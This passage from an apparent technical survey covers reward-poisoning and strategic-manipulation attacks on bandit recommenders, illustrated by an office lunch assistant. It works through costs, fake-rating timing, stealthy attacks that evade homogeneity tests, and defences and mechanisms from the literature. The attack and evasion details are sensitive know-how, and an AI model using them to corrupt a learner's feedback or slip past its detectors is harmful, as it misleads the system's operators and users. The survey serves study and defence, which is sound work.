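A learner can also discard its records at fixed intervals and start again. If the assistant restarts every 1,000 days, no false rating affects its choices for longer than that, but it repeats the heavy early exploration in every period. Under the 15/t schedule, each period has an honest exploration loss of about 10 and an attack cost of about 13, or 103 and 129 over ten periods. Restarting is in effect another exploration schedule, so the ratio of 1.25 still holds. It also gives an attacker who is still present ten opportunities to attack during heavy exploration, and it discards honest ratings as well as false ones.

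Suppose discounting shrinks the weight of each rating by 0.1 per cent a day. A's next honest rating then counts for more than its older ones. Until that rating arrives, A's average stays the same, because all of A's existing ratings lose weight at the same rate. On day 10,000 under the 15/t schedule, A's 37 false ratings together weigh little more than half of one new rating, so a single honest visit puts A back in front. The expected wait for that visit is about 2,200 days. Discounting also stops Alice from building up the attack in advance, since whatever she subtracts today soon counts for little.

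Discounting also reduces the weight of honest records. B's average comes to depend mostly on its latest rating, which exceeds 0.7 about one time in six, and the office then spends a few days at B before the average falls again. Discounting does more harm if an attacker arrives late. Without it, A has more than 9,900 ratings after 10,000 honest days, and an attacker would have to subtract about 990 points to pull its average down to B's 0.6. With discounting, A's record weighs only as much as about 1,000 fresh ratings, so subtracting a little over 100 points would be enough.

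No published analysis appears to cover restarts or discounting as defences against reward poisoning, and the figures above are only arithmetic for one example. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues suggest discounting, filtering or auditing the data a learner starts with, but leave this to future work. Feng and colleagues likewise list strategic behaviour in bandits with changing rewards as an open problem. Restarts and discounting are standard ways to track rewards that really change, and a learner could treat false ratings as such changes. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns, for a broader class of learning problems, that treating corruption this way gives weaker regret bounds than necessary, because a method that can track any change solves a more general problem than corruption. Algorithms designed to tolerate corruption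 try to avoid that loss.

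## How low the cost can go, and what limits a realistic attacker

Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the number of rounds in advance can steer UCB with changes that total about √(log T) points. Shiliang Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* presents an attack that needs about the same total without knowing the number of rounds, and proves that no attack on UCB can do much better. This limit applies to an attacker like Alice, who can change any rating to any value. Most real manipulators have to use fake accounts and stay within a fixed scale, and somebody may be checking the ratings.

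### Why one large change is cheaper than many small ones

UCB returns to venue A when A's allowance for uncertainty makes up for A's lower average. In the office, this allowance is 0.3 × √(log t / N), where N is the number of ratings A has. C's own allowance is close to zero once the assistant eats there nearly every day. If Alice leaves A's average L points below C's, the assistant therefore stays away from A until about day

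exp(N × (L / 0.3)²).

After a single visit to A, a lead of 0.3 for C lasts until day 3, a lead of 0.6 until day 55, a lead of 0.9 until about day 8,100, and a lead of 1.2 until about day 8.9 million.

Alice could also lengthen the wait by letting N grow, but the exponent contains the square of L and only the first power of N. Each visit costs her A's true gap of 0.3 plus the lead L. One visit with a lead of 0.6 costs 0.9. Four visits with a lead of 0.3 keep A away for equally long and cost 2.4. To keep A away for 10,000 days, she needs about 1.2 points if she makes the whole change on A's first visit, 5.9 if she spreads it over ten visits, and 39 if she spreads it over a hundred. (These figures ignore noise.)

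If she doesn't know how long the office will go on eating together, she cannot choose the right lead on the first visit. Zuo solves this by raising the margin by 10 per cent with every visit. After the rival's nth visit, Alice brings its average down to at most

(target's average) − 2β(N_K) − 3σ × 1.1ⁿ.

The barrier rises each time UCB returns to the rival, and it exceeds √(log t) after on the order of log log t visits. In the office, the bound is 12 visits to each rival in 10,000 days and 14 in 1,000,000. The attack of Jun and colleagues, with its margin fixed at the noise level, allows 85 and 126 visits over the same periods. Ignoring log log factors, Zuo's total cost is of order Kσ√(log T) plus the sum of the gaps.

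The proof of the lower bound considers two arms and the last round in which UCB picks the target. By then UCB has picked the target nearly T times, so the target's allowance is almost nothing. To lose the comparison, the better arm's average must be below the target's by at least its own allowance, although its honest average would be above by the gap. Alice must have made up the difference on all N of the better arm's ratings, and her total is smallest when N is 1. After subtracting something for noise, Zuo arrives at a minimum of about

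gap + 0.5σ√(log T).

For an office that chooses only between A and C for 10,000 days, the bound is 0.45 points. Zuo admits the bound is rather loose, but it establishes how fast the cost must grow.

The minimum manipulation Alice needs is greater against ε-greedy, because its random visits keep bringing in honest ratings that she has to offset. Zuo concludes that UCB, despite its popularity, is perhaps the easiest of these learners to exploit.

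### When the attacker does not know the learner

Both attacks on UCB use its formula. Liu and Shroff, in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, give an attack that works without knowing which algorithm the learner runs. The attacker keeps her own averages of the honest ratings. Whenever the learner picks a rival i, she subtracts

(honest average of i) − (honest average of the target) + β(N_i) + β(N_K),

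or nothing if this is negative. With high probability the amount is larger than the true gap every time, so the learner's regret guarantee helps the attacker, as it does under the oracle attack. Liu and Shroff prove that the attack succeeds at logarithmic cost against any learner with logarithmic regret.

An attacker who doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses has to make each change larger. On day 300 in the earlier example, Alice lowered A's rating by only 0.22 because A's record was already poor enough. If A's honest ratings average 0.70, the all-purpose attack subtracts 0.44 on the same day. Liu and Shroff compared the all-purpose attack with that of Jun and colleagues in simulations with two arms and 100,000 rounds. The all-purpose attack cost slightly more against ε-greedy and much more against UCB. It also worked on Thompson sampling.

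Another experiment tested an attacker who edits a stored batch of 1,000 ratings before the learner's next pick. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 trials. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the changes were less than 10 per cent of the original rewards for ε-greedy, 5 per cent for Thompson sampling and 2 per cent for UCB.

Adversarial bandit algorithms allow any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, rather than assuming that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. They guarantee only that the learner's total reward will fall short of the best single arm's total by a vanishing share of T. Exp3, the standard example, picks arms at random with changing probabilities and keeps the shortfall to order √T. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that these learners are still vulnerable to a hostile attacker, even though they are built for hostile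 rewards.

Suppose the attacker knows only the exponent α in the learner's regret bound T^α and must keep every false rating within the allowed range. If the target's reward is always at least ρ > 0, the attacker can report zero for every rival and leave the target's reward unchanged. The learner then loses at least ρ each time it picks a rival instead of the target, so its regret bound limits such picks, and therefore the attack cost, to order T^α/ρ. A learner with a tighter regret bound thus takes less manipulation to steer. If the target's reward can be zero, the attacker must also raise it by a small amount that shrinks over time, and the cost rises to order T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) for Exp3.

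Ma and Zhou also prove that any attack that works without knowledge of the learner's algorithm must cost at least order T^α against some learner. This lower bound matches the cost of their own attack when the target's rewards are bounded away from zero. For harder targets, the lowest possible cost is still unknown.

Against Exp3, the fraction of feedback an attacker must falsify still approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, but much more slowly than against UCB. Ma and Zhou ran Exp3 for a million rounds on two arms with constant rewards of 1 and 0.5, with the second as the target. Exp3 chose the target in 98.5 per cent of rounds under attack and 1.5 per cent without it, and the attack cost was about 14,500. When the target's reward was always 0 instead of 0.5, Exp3 chose it in 92.4 per cent of rounds under attack, at a cost of about 114,000.

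They also attacked ExpRb, a variant of Exp3 that allows for a corruption budget set in advance. On the arms with rewards of 1 and 0.5, ExpRb chose the target in 98.3 per cent of rounds when its budget was √T. With a budget of T^0.9, which is too large to keep Exp3's regret rate, it still chose the target in 63.2 per cent of rounds, but the attack cost rose to about 368,000. Low regret doesn't protect against some attackers, because if two products are equally popular, a seller can get a recommender to show only one of them without increasing the recommender's regret.

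### Fake ratings within the scale

The attacks above overwrite honest ratings. In the 2025 paper by Zeng and colleagues, the attacker can only add fake ratings, for example through fake accounts on a restaurant app, and these must stay within the rating scale. The learner treats them like any other ratings. However, the attacker can rate any arm at any time, including arms the learner isn't trying.

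The attack rests on what they call the suppression lemma. Write ℓ for the target's average minus 2β(N_K) minus 3σδ₀, where δ₀ is a number the attacker chooses. If a rival with N records has an average of ℓ or less, then with probability at least 1 − δ, UCB will not pick it again before round

exp(N × δ₀²).

This is the waiting time from the start of this section, with the lead L written as 3σδ₀ and 2β added in case the target's average later falls. N counts every record of the rival, real or fake, which matters to a forger.

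If the scale had no lower end, one fake rating per rival would be enough. Suppose A has ten ratings averaging 0.7 and the attacker wants its average at 0.1, which gives C a lead of 0.3. A single rating of −5.9 would do it. On a scale that starts at 0, she needs a batch of zeros instead. For a lowest rating r_min, the number is

N × (rival's average − ℓ) / (ℓ − r_min),

rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.6 / 0.1, or 60 zeros.

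She needs fewer than sixty zeros, because the zeros also increase N. If C's average stays at 0.4, twenty zeros would keep the learner from choosing A for 10,000 days. If she acts right after the first rating, she needs only eight zeros for A, which was rated 0.7, and seven for B, which was rated 0.6. For 1,000,000 days, she needs ten for each.

Each of the assistant's records is one day's average of ten people's ratings, so fifteen false days mean 150 false individual ratings, and twenty mean 200. The number of false ratings must grow at least like log T, because C's lead can never exceed 0.4 on this scale and only N can increase. An attacker can achieve the √(log T) cost only if they can push ratings below zero.

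Against ε-greedy, the earlier attack cost of about 19 points over 10,000 days converts directly into a number of false zeros. Each zero lowers A's total by 0.4 compared with a rating equal to C's mean. The attacker therefore needs 28 zeros to remove 11.1 points from A and 19 to remove 7.4 from B, for a total of 47 false days or 470 individual ratings. This number depends heavily on the mean of the target, C. If C's true mean were 0.05, each zero would lower a total by only 0.05, the gaps would be larger, and the attacker would need 888 false days.

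These figures assume that C's average is already accurate. Zeng and colleagues' guarantee requires ℓ to be above the lowest possible rating, and after one visit to C, 2β alone is 0.65. Even with a lead of 0.1, C would need about ten visits before the attacker could be sure. She could add a few zeros early, let the assistant learn more about C, and add the rest later.

Spreading out the fake ratings also makes them less conspicuous. Zeng and colleagues give a version of the attack that adds at most a fixed number at a time and then waits. The next batch must arrive before the rival's allowance gets it chosen again. In the office example, four zeros after A's first rating keep A from being chosen again until about day 43. Adding four more before then extends this to about day 32,000.

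Zeng and colleagues tested the attacks on data from MovieLens, a film-rating site. They took the 1,000 most active users and the 1,000 films with the most interactions, and recorded only whether each user had interacted with each film. In each trial they picked ten films at random as arms, made the least popular one the target, and simulated 100,000 rounds. After the early exploration, UCB chose the target in nearly all rounds, whether the attacker added the fakes all at once or at most five at a time. In a separate test on artificial data with ten arms, Thompson sampling chose the target in over 95 per cent of rounds after about 20,000.

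The film popularity data were real, but the learner was simulated and accepted every record without checking it. Zeng and colleagues list detection and filtering among their model's omissions.

### Checking whether an arm's ratings belong together

An operator can check for poisoning without knowing anyone's true preferences by using a homogeneity test developed by Wang and colleagues. After each new rating, the operator computes the arm's average so far and draws an interval of β(n) on either side, where n is the number of ratings. If the ratings are honest, the true mean is very likely to be inside every interval, so the test reports an attack as soon as the intervals have no value in common. The probability of a false alarm across all arms and rounds is at most δ.

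Alice's attack on ε-greedy fails this test. She reported −0.25 for A's first lunch, so with δ = 0.05 the first interval runs from −0.58 to 0.08. By day 300, A has twenty ratings averaging 0.33, and the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.44, which doesn't overlap the first. She would fail even if she kept her reports within the scale. If she reported five zeros and then let the average rise, the interval after the fifth zero would run from −0.18 to 0.18, still entirely below the day-300 interval.

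The test can also catch fake accounts. If A first receives an honest 0.7, the fourth false zero after it triggers the test. But the order matters, because the test compares running averages. If eight false zeros arrive before the honest 0.7, the average moves only from 0 to 0.08, which is too little to trigger the test.

Wang and colleagues prove that for UCB and ε-greedy, an undetected attack will very probably fail if the first rating of the first arm played is more than β(1) above the target's true mean. To avoid detection, the attacker must keep that arm's average within β(1) + β(n) of its first recorded rating, and β(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. She could lower that first rating, but she has not yet seen any ratings of the target, so she cannot know how far to lower it. She can make a better guess for arms tried later, so she lowers their first ratings well below that of the first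 arm. She then subtracts the same amount from each later rating, so that each arm's ratings look like those of a consistently mediocre restaurant.

When the first rating is below the threshold, Wang and colleagues give an attack that succeeds at logarithmic cost and sets off the alarm with probability at most δ. In the office, β(1) is 0.325, so the threshold is 0.725 when C is the target. The first rating exceeds this about 40 per cent of the time if the assistant starts with A, but only about 11 per cent of the time if it starts with B. The test gives much better protection when the first arm's advantage over the target is large relative to the noise.

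The attack is still slow when the first rating is just under the threshold. The bound on UCB's visits to the first arm is 9σ² log T divided by the square of the rating's distance to the threshold. Over 10,000 days, this bound is about 53 visits for a first rating of 0.60 and about 1,330 for one of 0.70.

An attacker who knows the true means evades the test, because the oracle attack subtracts a constant from each rival's ratings and leaves them as homogeneous as honest data. The test therefore works only against an attacker who has to learn the gaps between the means during the attack, and someone who has eaten at all three venues for years has less to learn.

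In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test caught the attack of Jun and colleagues with high probability, usually before the target had many visits. The stealthy attack went undetected throughout. Wang and colleagues also constructed learners with unusual selection rules that a stealthy attack almost always defeats, so the protection they prove for UCB and ε-greedy doesn't extend to every algorithm. They leave open what the operator should do after an alarm. An alarm shows that A's ratings have changed, but the cause could be a new cook rather than forged ratings.

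### When ratings of different options are linked

So far, lowering A's ratings has not affected the learner's estimate for C. Many recommenders instead predict ratings from features that options share, such as price or cuisine. In a linear bandit, each arm has a list of features x, and its mean reward is x·θ, where θ is a list of weights the learner must estimate. A false rating for one arm then changes the estimates for others, which can hinder the attacker.

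Ignoring C, suppose a fourth venue, D, serves half of A's menu and half of B's, and its ratings average 0.65, midway between A's 0.7 and B's 0.6. The assistant uses the menus to predict ratings. An attacker who wants the office to eat at D nearly every day must leave most of D's ratings alone, or her cost will grow in proportion to T. But thousands of honest ratings of D keep the average of the assistant's estimates for A and B at 0.65, so at least one of the two always looks as good as D. If she lowers the estimate for A to 0.6, for example, the estimate for B rises to 0.7 and the assistant chooses B.

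The attacker can, however, make B the best venue by leaving it at 0.6 and reporting ratings of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for D. These ratings are consistent with the menus and put B ahead by 0.1.

*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) turned this reasoning into an exact condition: there must be false weights θ′ that give the target its true mean reward and rank it above every other arm. Finding such weights is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve. If none exist, no attack whose cost grows more slowly than T can promote the target. This protection disappears when each arm has its own feature, as in the ordinary bandit, because the attacker can then lower one arm's estimate without changing the others.

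Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extend the condition to linear Markov decision processes, in which each choice also affects the situation the learner faces next. The attacker now has a target policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation. Their program looks for false reward weights, within a size limit, that maximise a margin ε under two requirements:

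- In every situation the target policy reaches, its action must have a long-run value at least ε higher than any other action.
- The rewards for the target policy's own actions must stay as they are, so that the attacker pays nothing once the learner complies.

An attack can succeed with little reward poisoning against every learner whose average regret goes to zero if and only if the largest ε is positive. For D, the largest ε is zero, so no such attack exists. When each episode has only one step, this condition reduces to the one for linear bandits.

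The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a two-stage attack for an attacker who has to estimate it. The attack has a cost of order T^(3/4), but only under further conditions on what the attacker can observe and how the learner works.

They tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car that has to climb a hill, and a pendulum. These tasks aren't linear, so they first trained a model to find features that make the tasks approximately linear. They collected 100 versions that the program classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes. Judged by the learner's final behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 97 to 100 per cent of the vulnerable versions, depending on the task, and failed on 88 to 93 per cent of the robust ones.

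The same task could be found vulnerable in one training run and robust in another because the features differed. The guarantee applies to the linear description the learner uses, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say it may not hold for the underlying task. The guarantee also depends on the attacker's target. In the lunch example, the menus protect the office from being steered to the compromise venue, D, but not from being steered to B, which is worse.

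## Interested parties who can change only their own option's rewards

The attackers discussed so far could falsify any venue's ratings. Feng and colleagues ask how many extra visits an owner can gain by changing only their own venue's ratings.

In this model, the owner of arm i has a budget B_i. Whenever the learner picks the arm, the owner sees the true reward and can add any positive or negative amount to it, as long as the absolute amounts total no more than B_i over all T rounds. Owners know their own history but not each other's rewards. The best arm has no budget because boosting it would only help the learner.

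Feng and colleagues prove the same guarantee for UCB, for ε-greedy with a schedule of cK/t, and for Thompson sampling. Whatever the owners do, the regret is at most of order

max{B, K ln T},

where B is the sum of the inferior arms' budgets. These learners have regret of order K ln T even when all feedback is honest, so small budgets make little difference and large ones do damage in proportion to their size.

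### How many visits a budget can buy

The proof for UCB limits how often the learner picks each inferior arm. If Δ_i is the gap between the best arm and arm i, the expected number of picks is at most

max{3B_i/Δ_i, 81σ² ln T/Δ_i²} + 3.

Once UCB has picked arm i as many times as the larger of the two terms in the brackets, the owner's entire budget can raise the arm's average reward by at most a third of the gap, because the additions are averaged over all those picks. The allowance for uncertainty has also shrunk to at most a third of the gap, so arm i remains at least a third of the gap short of the best arm.

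UCB can now pick arm i only if arm i's honest ratings average at least a third of the gap above its true mean, or if the best arm's average rating plus its allowance is below its true mean. For any given numbers of picks, each of these events has probability at most T^(−9/2). Together they add at most two expected picks over all rounds, and the compulsory first pick raises the extra term to three.

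Suppose the owner of C has 30 rating points to spend over 10,000 days. C's gap to A is 0.3, so the budget term is 3 × 30/0.3, or 300. The logarithmic term is smaller, at 83, so the office eats at C on at most about 303 days on average and loses at most 91 points of true reward. With the same budget, B's owner could get up to 903 days, but the office would lose no more in total because B is only 0.1 worse than A. For a large budget, the bound on the loss is about three points per point spent, whatever the gap.

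The figure of 303 depends on averaging ten ratings, which keeps the noise low. If the assistant learned from one person's rating a day, σ could be as high as 0.5, and the bound would be about 2,075 days. Nearly all of that would come from the logarithmic term, which applies even if the owner doesn't manipulate any ratings.

A direct calculation that ignores noise gives a lower number. After n visits, C's average is 0.4 + 30/n, and with its allowance C stays competitive with A for about 131 visits. Without the 30 points, C would get about nine visits. The owner therefore uses about a quarter of a point for each additional lunch.

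### Why owners spend everything at the start

Feng and colleagues prove that, against UCB, an owner's dominant strategy is to spend the whole budget the first time the learner picks their arm, meaning that this is best whatever the other owners do. The result isn't obvious, because an owner might expect to do better by waiting until the competition has weakened. Early spending brings many early visits, which shrink the arm's own allowance and dilute the boost while the other arms still have large allowances.

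The proof compares adding all of C's extra points at once with any other plan its owner might follow. It assumes that each venue's nth meal earns the same honest rating under both plans. UCB's choice between A and B depends only on their own records, so it visits them in the same order under both plans, though perhaps at different speeds. If C has had the same number of visits under both plans by some day, the records of A and B are identical too. C's score is then at least as high under the early plan, because its average already includes all the added points, so C gets the next visit under the early plan whenever it would under the other. Any lead the early plan has can shrink by only one visit at a time, so it would have to reach a tie before falling behind, and C therefore never has fewer visits under the early plan.

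If ratings must stay between 0 and 1, C's owner cannot add 30 points to a single rating. The dominant strategy is then to raise every rating to 1 until the budget runs out, which takes about 50 visits. By the same noise-free arithmetic, those visits fill most of the first 58 days. Honest ratings of 0.4 then gradually pull the average down, and C again gets about 131 visits in total.

Because every owner has a dominant strategy, it is clear what they would all do in a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Feng and colleagues use this to test whether competition between owners might hold the damage below the upper bound. They find that the regret in equilibrium is at least

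Δ_min × (sum of B_i/2Δ_i) − a term of order ln T/Δ_min,

where Δ_min is the smallest gap to the best arm. The regret thus still grows in proportion to the budgets. The constants are loose, and if only C's owner has a budget, the lower bound says nothing about the office until that budget exceeds about 200 points. The same lower bound holds for ε-greedy and Thompson sampling if the owners spend everything at once, but it is an open question whether rational owners would do so against those learners.

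Feng and colleagues simulated three arms with true means of 5, 8 and 10, and gave the two worse arms budgets of 0, 10 or 100 each. Over 10,000 rounds, regret rose roughly linearly with the total budget, and Thompson sampling did better than the other two learners. Giving the best arm a budget as well made little difference, because the learner picked it so often that the added reward hardly affected its average.

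### The condition that protects the best arm

Alice, who could alter every venue's ratings, needed about 19 points to send the office to C on nearly all of the 10,000 days when the learner was ε-greedy with a schedule of 15/t. The 303 days are for UCB, but the contrast is just as large when the learner is the same. The theorem of Jun and colleagues implies that, with 95 per cent probability, Alice could make UCB choose C on all but 22 days using at most 24 points. Against ε-greedy, an owner with 30 points could keep C's average above A's for about 100 visits, after which C would get another 20 or so by chance.

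Alice does so much better because she lowers A's ratings, which keeps away the diners who would correct A's record. Feng and colleagues' result assumes that nobody lowers the best arm's reward. It doesn't assume that the owners are rational or act separately, so a single adversary who controlled every inferior arm, and raised or lowered its rewards at will, would face the same limit. But the office doesn't know in advance which venue is best, so in practice it would have to protect all of them from false low ratings.

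Upward bias is harmless in this sense even when it affects the best arm. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that pays users to try options they would otherwise skip, where the payment may bias their ratings. It shows that UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling keep regret and total payments to order ln T.

An owner who can also post fake ratings of rivals is not bound by this limit. In the earlier lunch example, eight false zeros for A and seven for B kept UCB at C for 10,000 days, provided that C's average was already accurate. Those fifteen zeros fall a total of 9.8 points below the true means. C's owner would get nearly every lunch with that budget, whereas using three times as much on C's own ratings yields about 131 lunches. Zeng and colleagues, who proposed this kind of attack, add that a more natural-looking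 mixture of fake ratings also works if its average is low enough, though it takes more ratings.

The attack's success depends heavily on when the fake ratings are posted. In a million-round version of their MovieLens test, Zeng and colleagues found that UCB chose the target film 99.68 per cent of the time when the attacker timed the fake ratings according to their method. When the attacker posted the same number of equally low ratings for each film at random times, UCB chose the target 0.02 per cent of the time.

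A platform that accepts ratings only from paying customers would come closer to the conditions Feng et al. assume, since C's owner would have to buy meals at A to lower A's average. The ten colleagues could still mark A down for their own reasons, because they rate every venue they visit.

### Owners who keep part of the reward

Some parties care about more than being chosen. A contractor, for example, wants work but also wants to keep as much of the client's money as possible. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models this with arms that receive a private reward each time the learner picks them, pass some of it to a party called the principal, and keep the rest.

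Under this model, a learner with a good regret guarantee can end up with almost nothing. For example, suppose a principal uses the adversarial bandit algorithm Exp3 to choose between two contractors, who produce values of 1 and 0.8 per job. If the contractors compete, the first passes on slightly more than 0.8 to the principal, gets nearly all the jobs and keeps about 0.2 per round, while the second gets nothing. If neither passes anything on, Exp3 picks them about equally often, and they keep 0.5 and 0.4 per round on average. Both contractors prefer this outcome, in which the principal receives nothing.

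Each contractor needs a way to punish the other for breaking the arrangement. This is easy when they can see each other's payments, because each can threaten to pass on everything as soon as the other passes on anything. Braverman and colleagues show that contractors can also collude when they see only who gets each job. A contractor who has had fewer jobs, and is less likely to get the next one, passes on a tiny amount. The principal's learner responds by picking that contractor more often, which evens out the shares. A contractor who falls too far behind starts passing on everything.

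With an Exp3-type learner, the principal's total revenue is then at most about T^(3/4), which as a share of T shrinks toward zero as T grows. Either contractor could gain at most a similarly small amount by deviating. The learner's regret is still low because it is measured against what the best single contractor passed on, and neither passed on much.

The theorem covers every learner with low regret against arbitrary rewards. For two arms, it holds whatever their average values. For K arms, Braverman and colleagues prove it when the best arm's mean exceeds the second best's by at most 1/K of the best arm's mean. They show that such an equilibrium exists, but not that the arms would settle on it. They leave open whether the same learners also have equilibria that are good for the principal.

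Their remedy resembles a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The principal first asks each arm to report its mean, then tells the arm with the highest report to pass on the second-highest reported mean in every round. If the arm fails to do so, the principal stops using it for the rest of that phase. At the end, the principal gives each arm a few extra rounds, with the number based on its report so that reporting truthfully is the arm's best strategy. The principal's average revenue approaches the second-best mean, which is 0.8 per job in the example. Braverman and colleagues also prove that no truthful mechanism of this kind can guarantee more.

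The mechanism lets an arm pass on more than it earned in a given round, which is sometimes impossible. For example, an online shop can hide a sale from an advertiser but can't invent one. Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025), in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, forbid this and note that the learner's total shortfall from the second-best mean over T rounds is then of order T^(2/3) under the earlier approach. They reduce it to order ln T when the gaps between the arms' means are fixed. Their learner tries the arms in turn and drops those that appear worse, so an arm that withholds reward risks early elimination. The surviving arm must keep passing on about as much as the runner-up did, or it is no longer chosen and loses a final bonus. Each arm's dominant strategy is to pass on everything it earns.

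### Owners whose improvements are real

Feng and colleagues count a free dessert as manipulation, but *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) treats such improvements as a benefit to the principal. Its arms are workers on an online platform. Each can cut corners or put in extra effort to raise quality, up to a personal maximum. Workers want many jobs and little effort, and they see only their own jobs.

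Competition can now benefit the principal. If everyone knows the highest quality any worker can reach, and at least two workers can reach it, UCB and ε-greedy both have an equilibrium in which those workers always deliver it. A worker who delivers less loses jobs to the others. The principal's average reward approaches that top level, which is higher than any arm's mean would be without extra effort.

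With enough top workers, no equilibrium gives the principal less than top quality. The number needed depends on how much effort top quality takes. On a quality scale that runs to 1, three top workers are enough if they average 0.7 without extra effort, but six are needed if they average 0.4. When nobody knows the top level, Esmaeili and colleagues add a short round of bidding before UCB starts. This guarantees an equilibrium in which the principal receives the second-highest of the workers' maximum qualities.

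Esmaeili and colleagues also consider workers who don't behave as the equilibrium predicts. As long as some workers never cut corners, UCB and ε-greedy still give the principal, on average, at least the natural mean of the best of these honest workers. To prove this, they had to improve on the factor of 3 in the bound of Feng and colleagues, which would let a worker take up to three times as many jobs as their effort justified. They show that a worker who gets a fixed share of all jobs must, in the long run, make up the full gap to the best honest worker on each job they get. In the lunch example, C's owner would have to add about 0.3 points per visit to keep a steady share of the lunches, rather than the 0.1 implied by the earlier bound.

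A strict auction does not guarantee the principal a minimum share of the possible revenue, even when every worker is honest. Esmaeili and colleagues analyse a mechanism, modelled on that of Braverman and colleagues, that permanently drops a top bidder after a single poor result. In their example, each honest worker has a small, constant chance of falling short on each job. The mechanism soon drops the workers it relies on, and the principal's total revenue is almost certain to be a vanishing share of what the workers could have produced.

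## When the feedback is a choice between two options

Many systems show a person two options and record which one they choose, without ever asking for a rating. A learner that works from such choices is a dueling bandit. In each round it picks two arms to compare, and its only feedback is the winner. The usual reason for collecting feedback this way, given in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022), is that people find it easier and quicker to compare two things than to score them.

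Suppose the assistant names two venues each morning and asks one of the ten colleagues, picked at random, which one they prefer. If the colleagues rated the venues, they would give these ratings, which average 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 as before.

| Colleagues | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The assistant observes none of these numbers and can learn only that A beats B in 60 per cent of duels, A beats C in 70 per cent, and B always beats C. A matrix of such win probabilities defines a dueling bandit problem, where p_ij is the probability that arm i beats arm j and p_ji = 1 − p_ij.

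### Two definitions of the best option

A is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other arm more than half the time. B is the Borda winner, the arm with the highest average win rate against the others. B averages 0.70, compared with 0.65 for A and 0.15 for C, because the three people who dislike A are all content with B.

For an arm i, the Condorcet gap Δ_i is the probability that the Condorcet winner beats it, minus one half. In the office, the gap is 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C. The regret for a round is the sum of the gaps of the two arms in the duel, although some authors halve it. Offering B and C gives a regret of 0.3, and regret is zero only when the assistant names A twice, which amounts to going to A without asking. Borda regret is the Borda winner's average win rate minus the mean of the two arms' average win rates. Naming A twice gives a Borda regret of 0.05 a day.

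A Condorcet winner doesn't always exist. If a third of the voters rank the venues A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) therefore uses the Borda winner, and lets the win probabilities change arbitrarily from round to round. It proves that the lowest achievable regret with K options over T rounds is then of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, whereas a learner in an ordinary bandit problem with equally arbitrary rewards can keep regret to about √(KT). For 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464, compared with 100 for √T.

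In the office example, A wins most of its duels with B, and only duels against C reveal that B has the higher average. The assistant therefore has to keep offering C long after learning that C is the worst of the three, which causes the extra regret.

The definition of the winner also determines which votes are worth falsifying. To stop A from being the Condorcet winner, an attacker must flip votes in duels that include A. But the attacker can change the Borda winner by flipping only votes between B and C. If C won slightly more than one in ten of its duels with B, B's average would fall below 0.65 and A would become the Borda winner.

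### What it takes to reverse a duel

An attacker can change a vote only by flipping it, so every change has the same size and the attack cost is the number of flips.

Venue A wins 70 of 100 honest duels against venue C. If the attacker turns 20 of those wins into losses, the venues tie at 50 each, so flipping one vote in five is enough to erase A's lead. Flipping 40 reverses the result, giving C 70 wins and A 30. At that rate, if an assistant ran this duel every day, the attacker would have to flip 4,000 votes in 10,000 days.

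A good learner soon stops running a duel whose result looks settled. The relative upper confidence bound algorithm, or RUCB, is a dueling version of UCB. It adds an allowance of √(α log t / N) to each recorded win rate, where N is the number of duels between the two arms and α controls how much the algorithm explores. An arm remains a candidate for the best as long as its win rate plus this allowance is at least one half against every rival. If A has won 30 per cent of its recorded duels with C, it stops being a candidate once the allowance falls below 0.2. With α at 0.6, this takes 138 duels over 10,000 days, and the attacker flips the results of 55 of them.

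| C's recorded win rate against A | Duels in 10,000 days | Flips | Duels in 1,000,000 days | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 553 | 166 | 829 | 249 |
| 0.7 | 138 | 55 | 207 | 83 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 21 | 52 | 31 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 15 | 33 | 23 |

These figures ignore noise. As with ratings, the most extreme falsification requires the least manipulation overall. But C can at most win every duel, so the number of flips needed against RUCB grows in proportion to log T, and there is no equivalent of the attacks on UCB that need only √(log T) manipulation. To install C, the attacker must also reverse C's duels with B, which takes about 22 more flips and brings the total to about 40 false votes over 10,000 days.

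From then on, the assistant names C twice each morning, so the attacker has no votes left to flip. Promoting C through its ratings took a lot of tampering because honest ratings of C kept arriving. In a duel, a vote for C is also a vote against its rival, and once C is paired only with itself, no honest votes arrive to correct the record. If the learner had to show two different options every time, the attacker would have to keep flipping votes. Keeping C level with A would take a flip on one day in five, or 2,000 in all, though the rule would also make the office consider an inferior venue every day.

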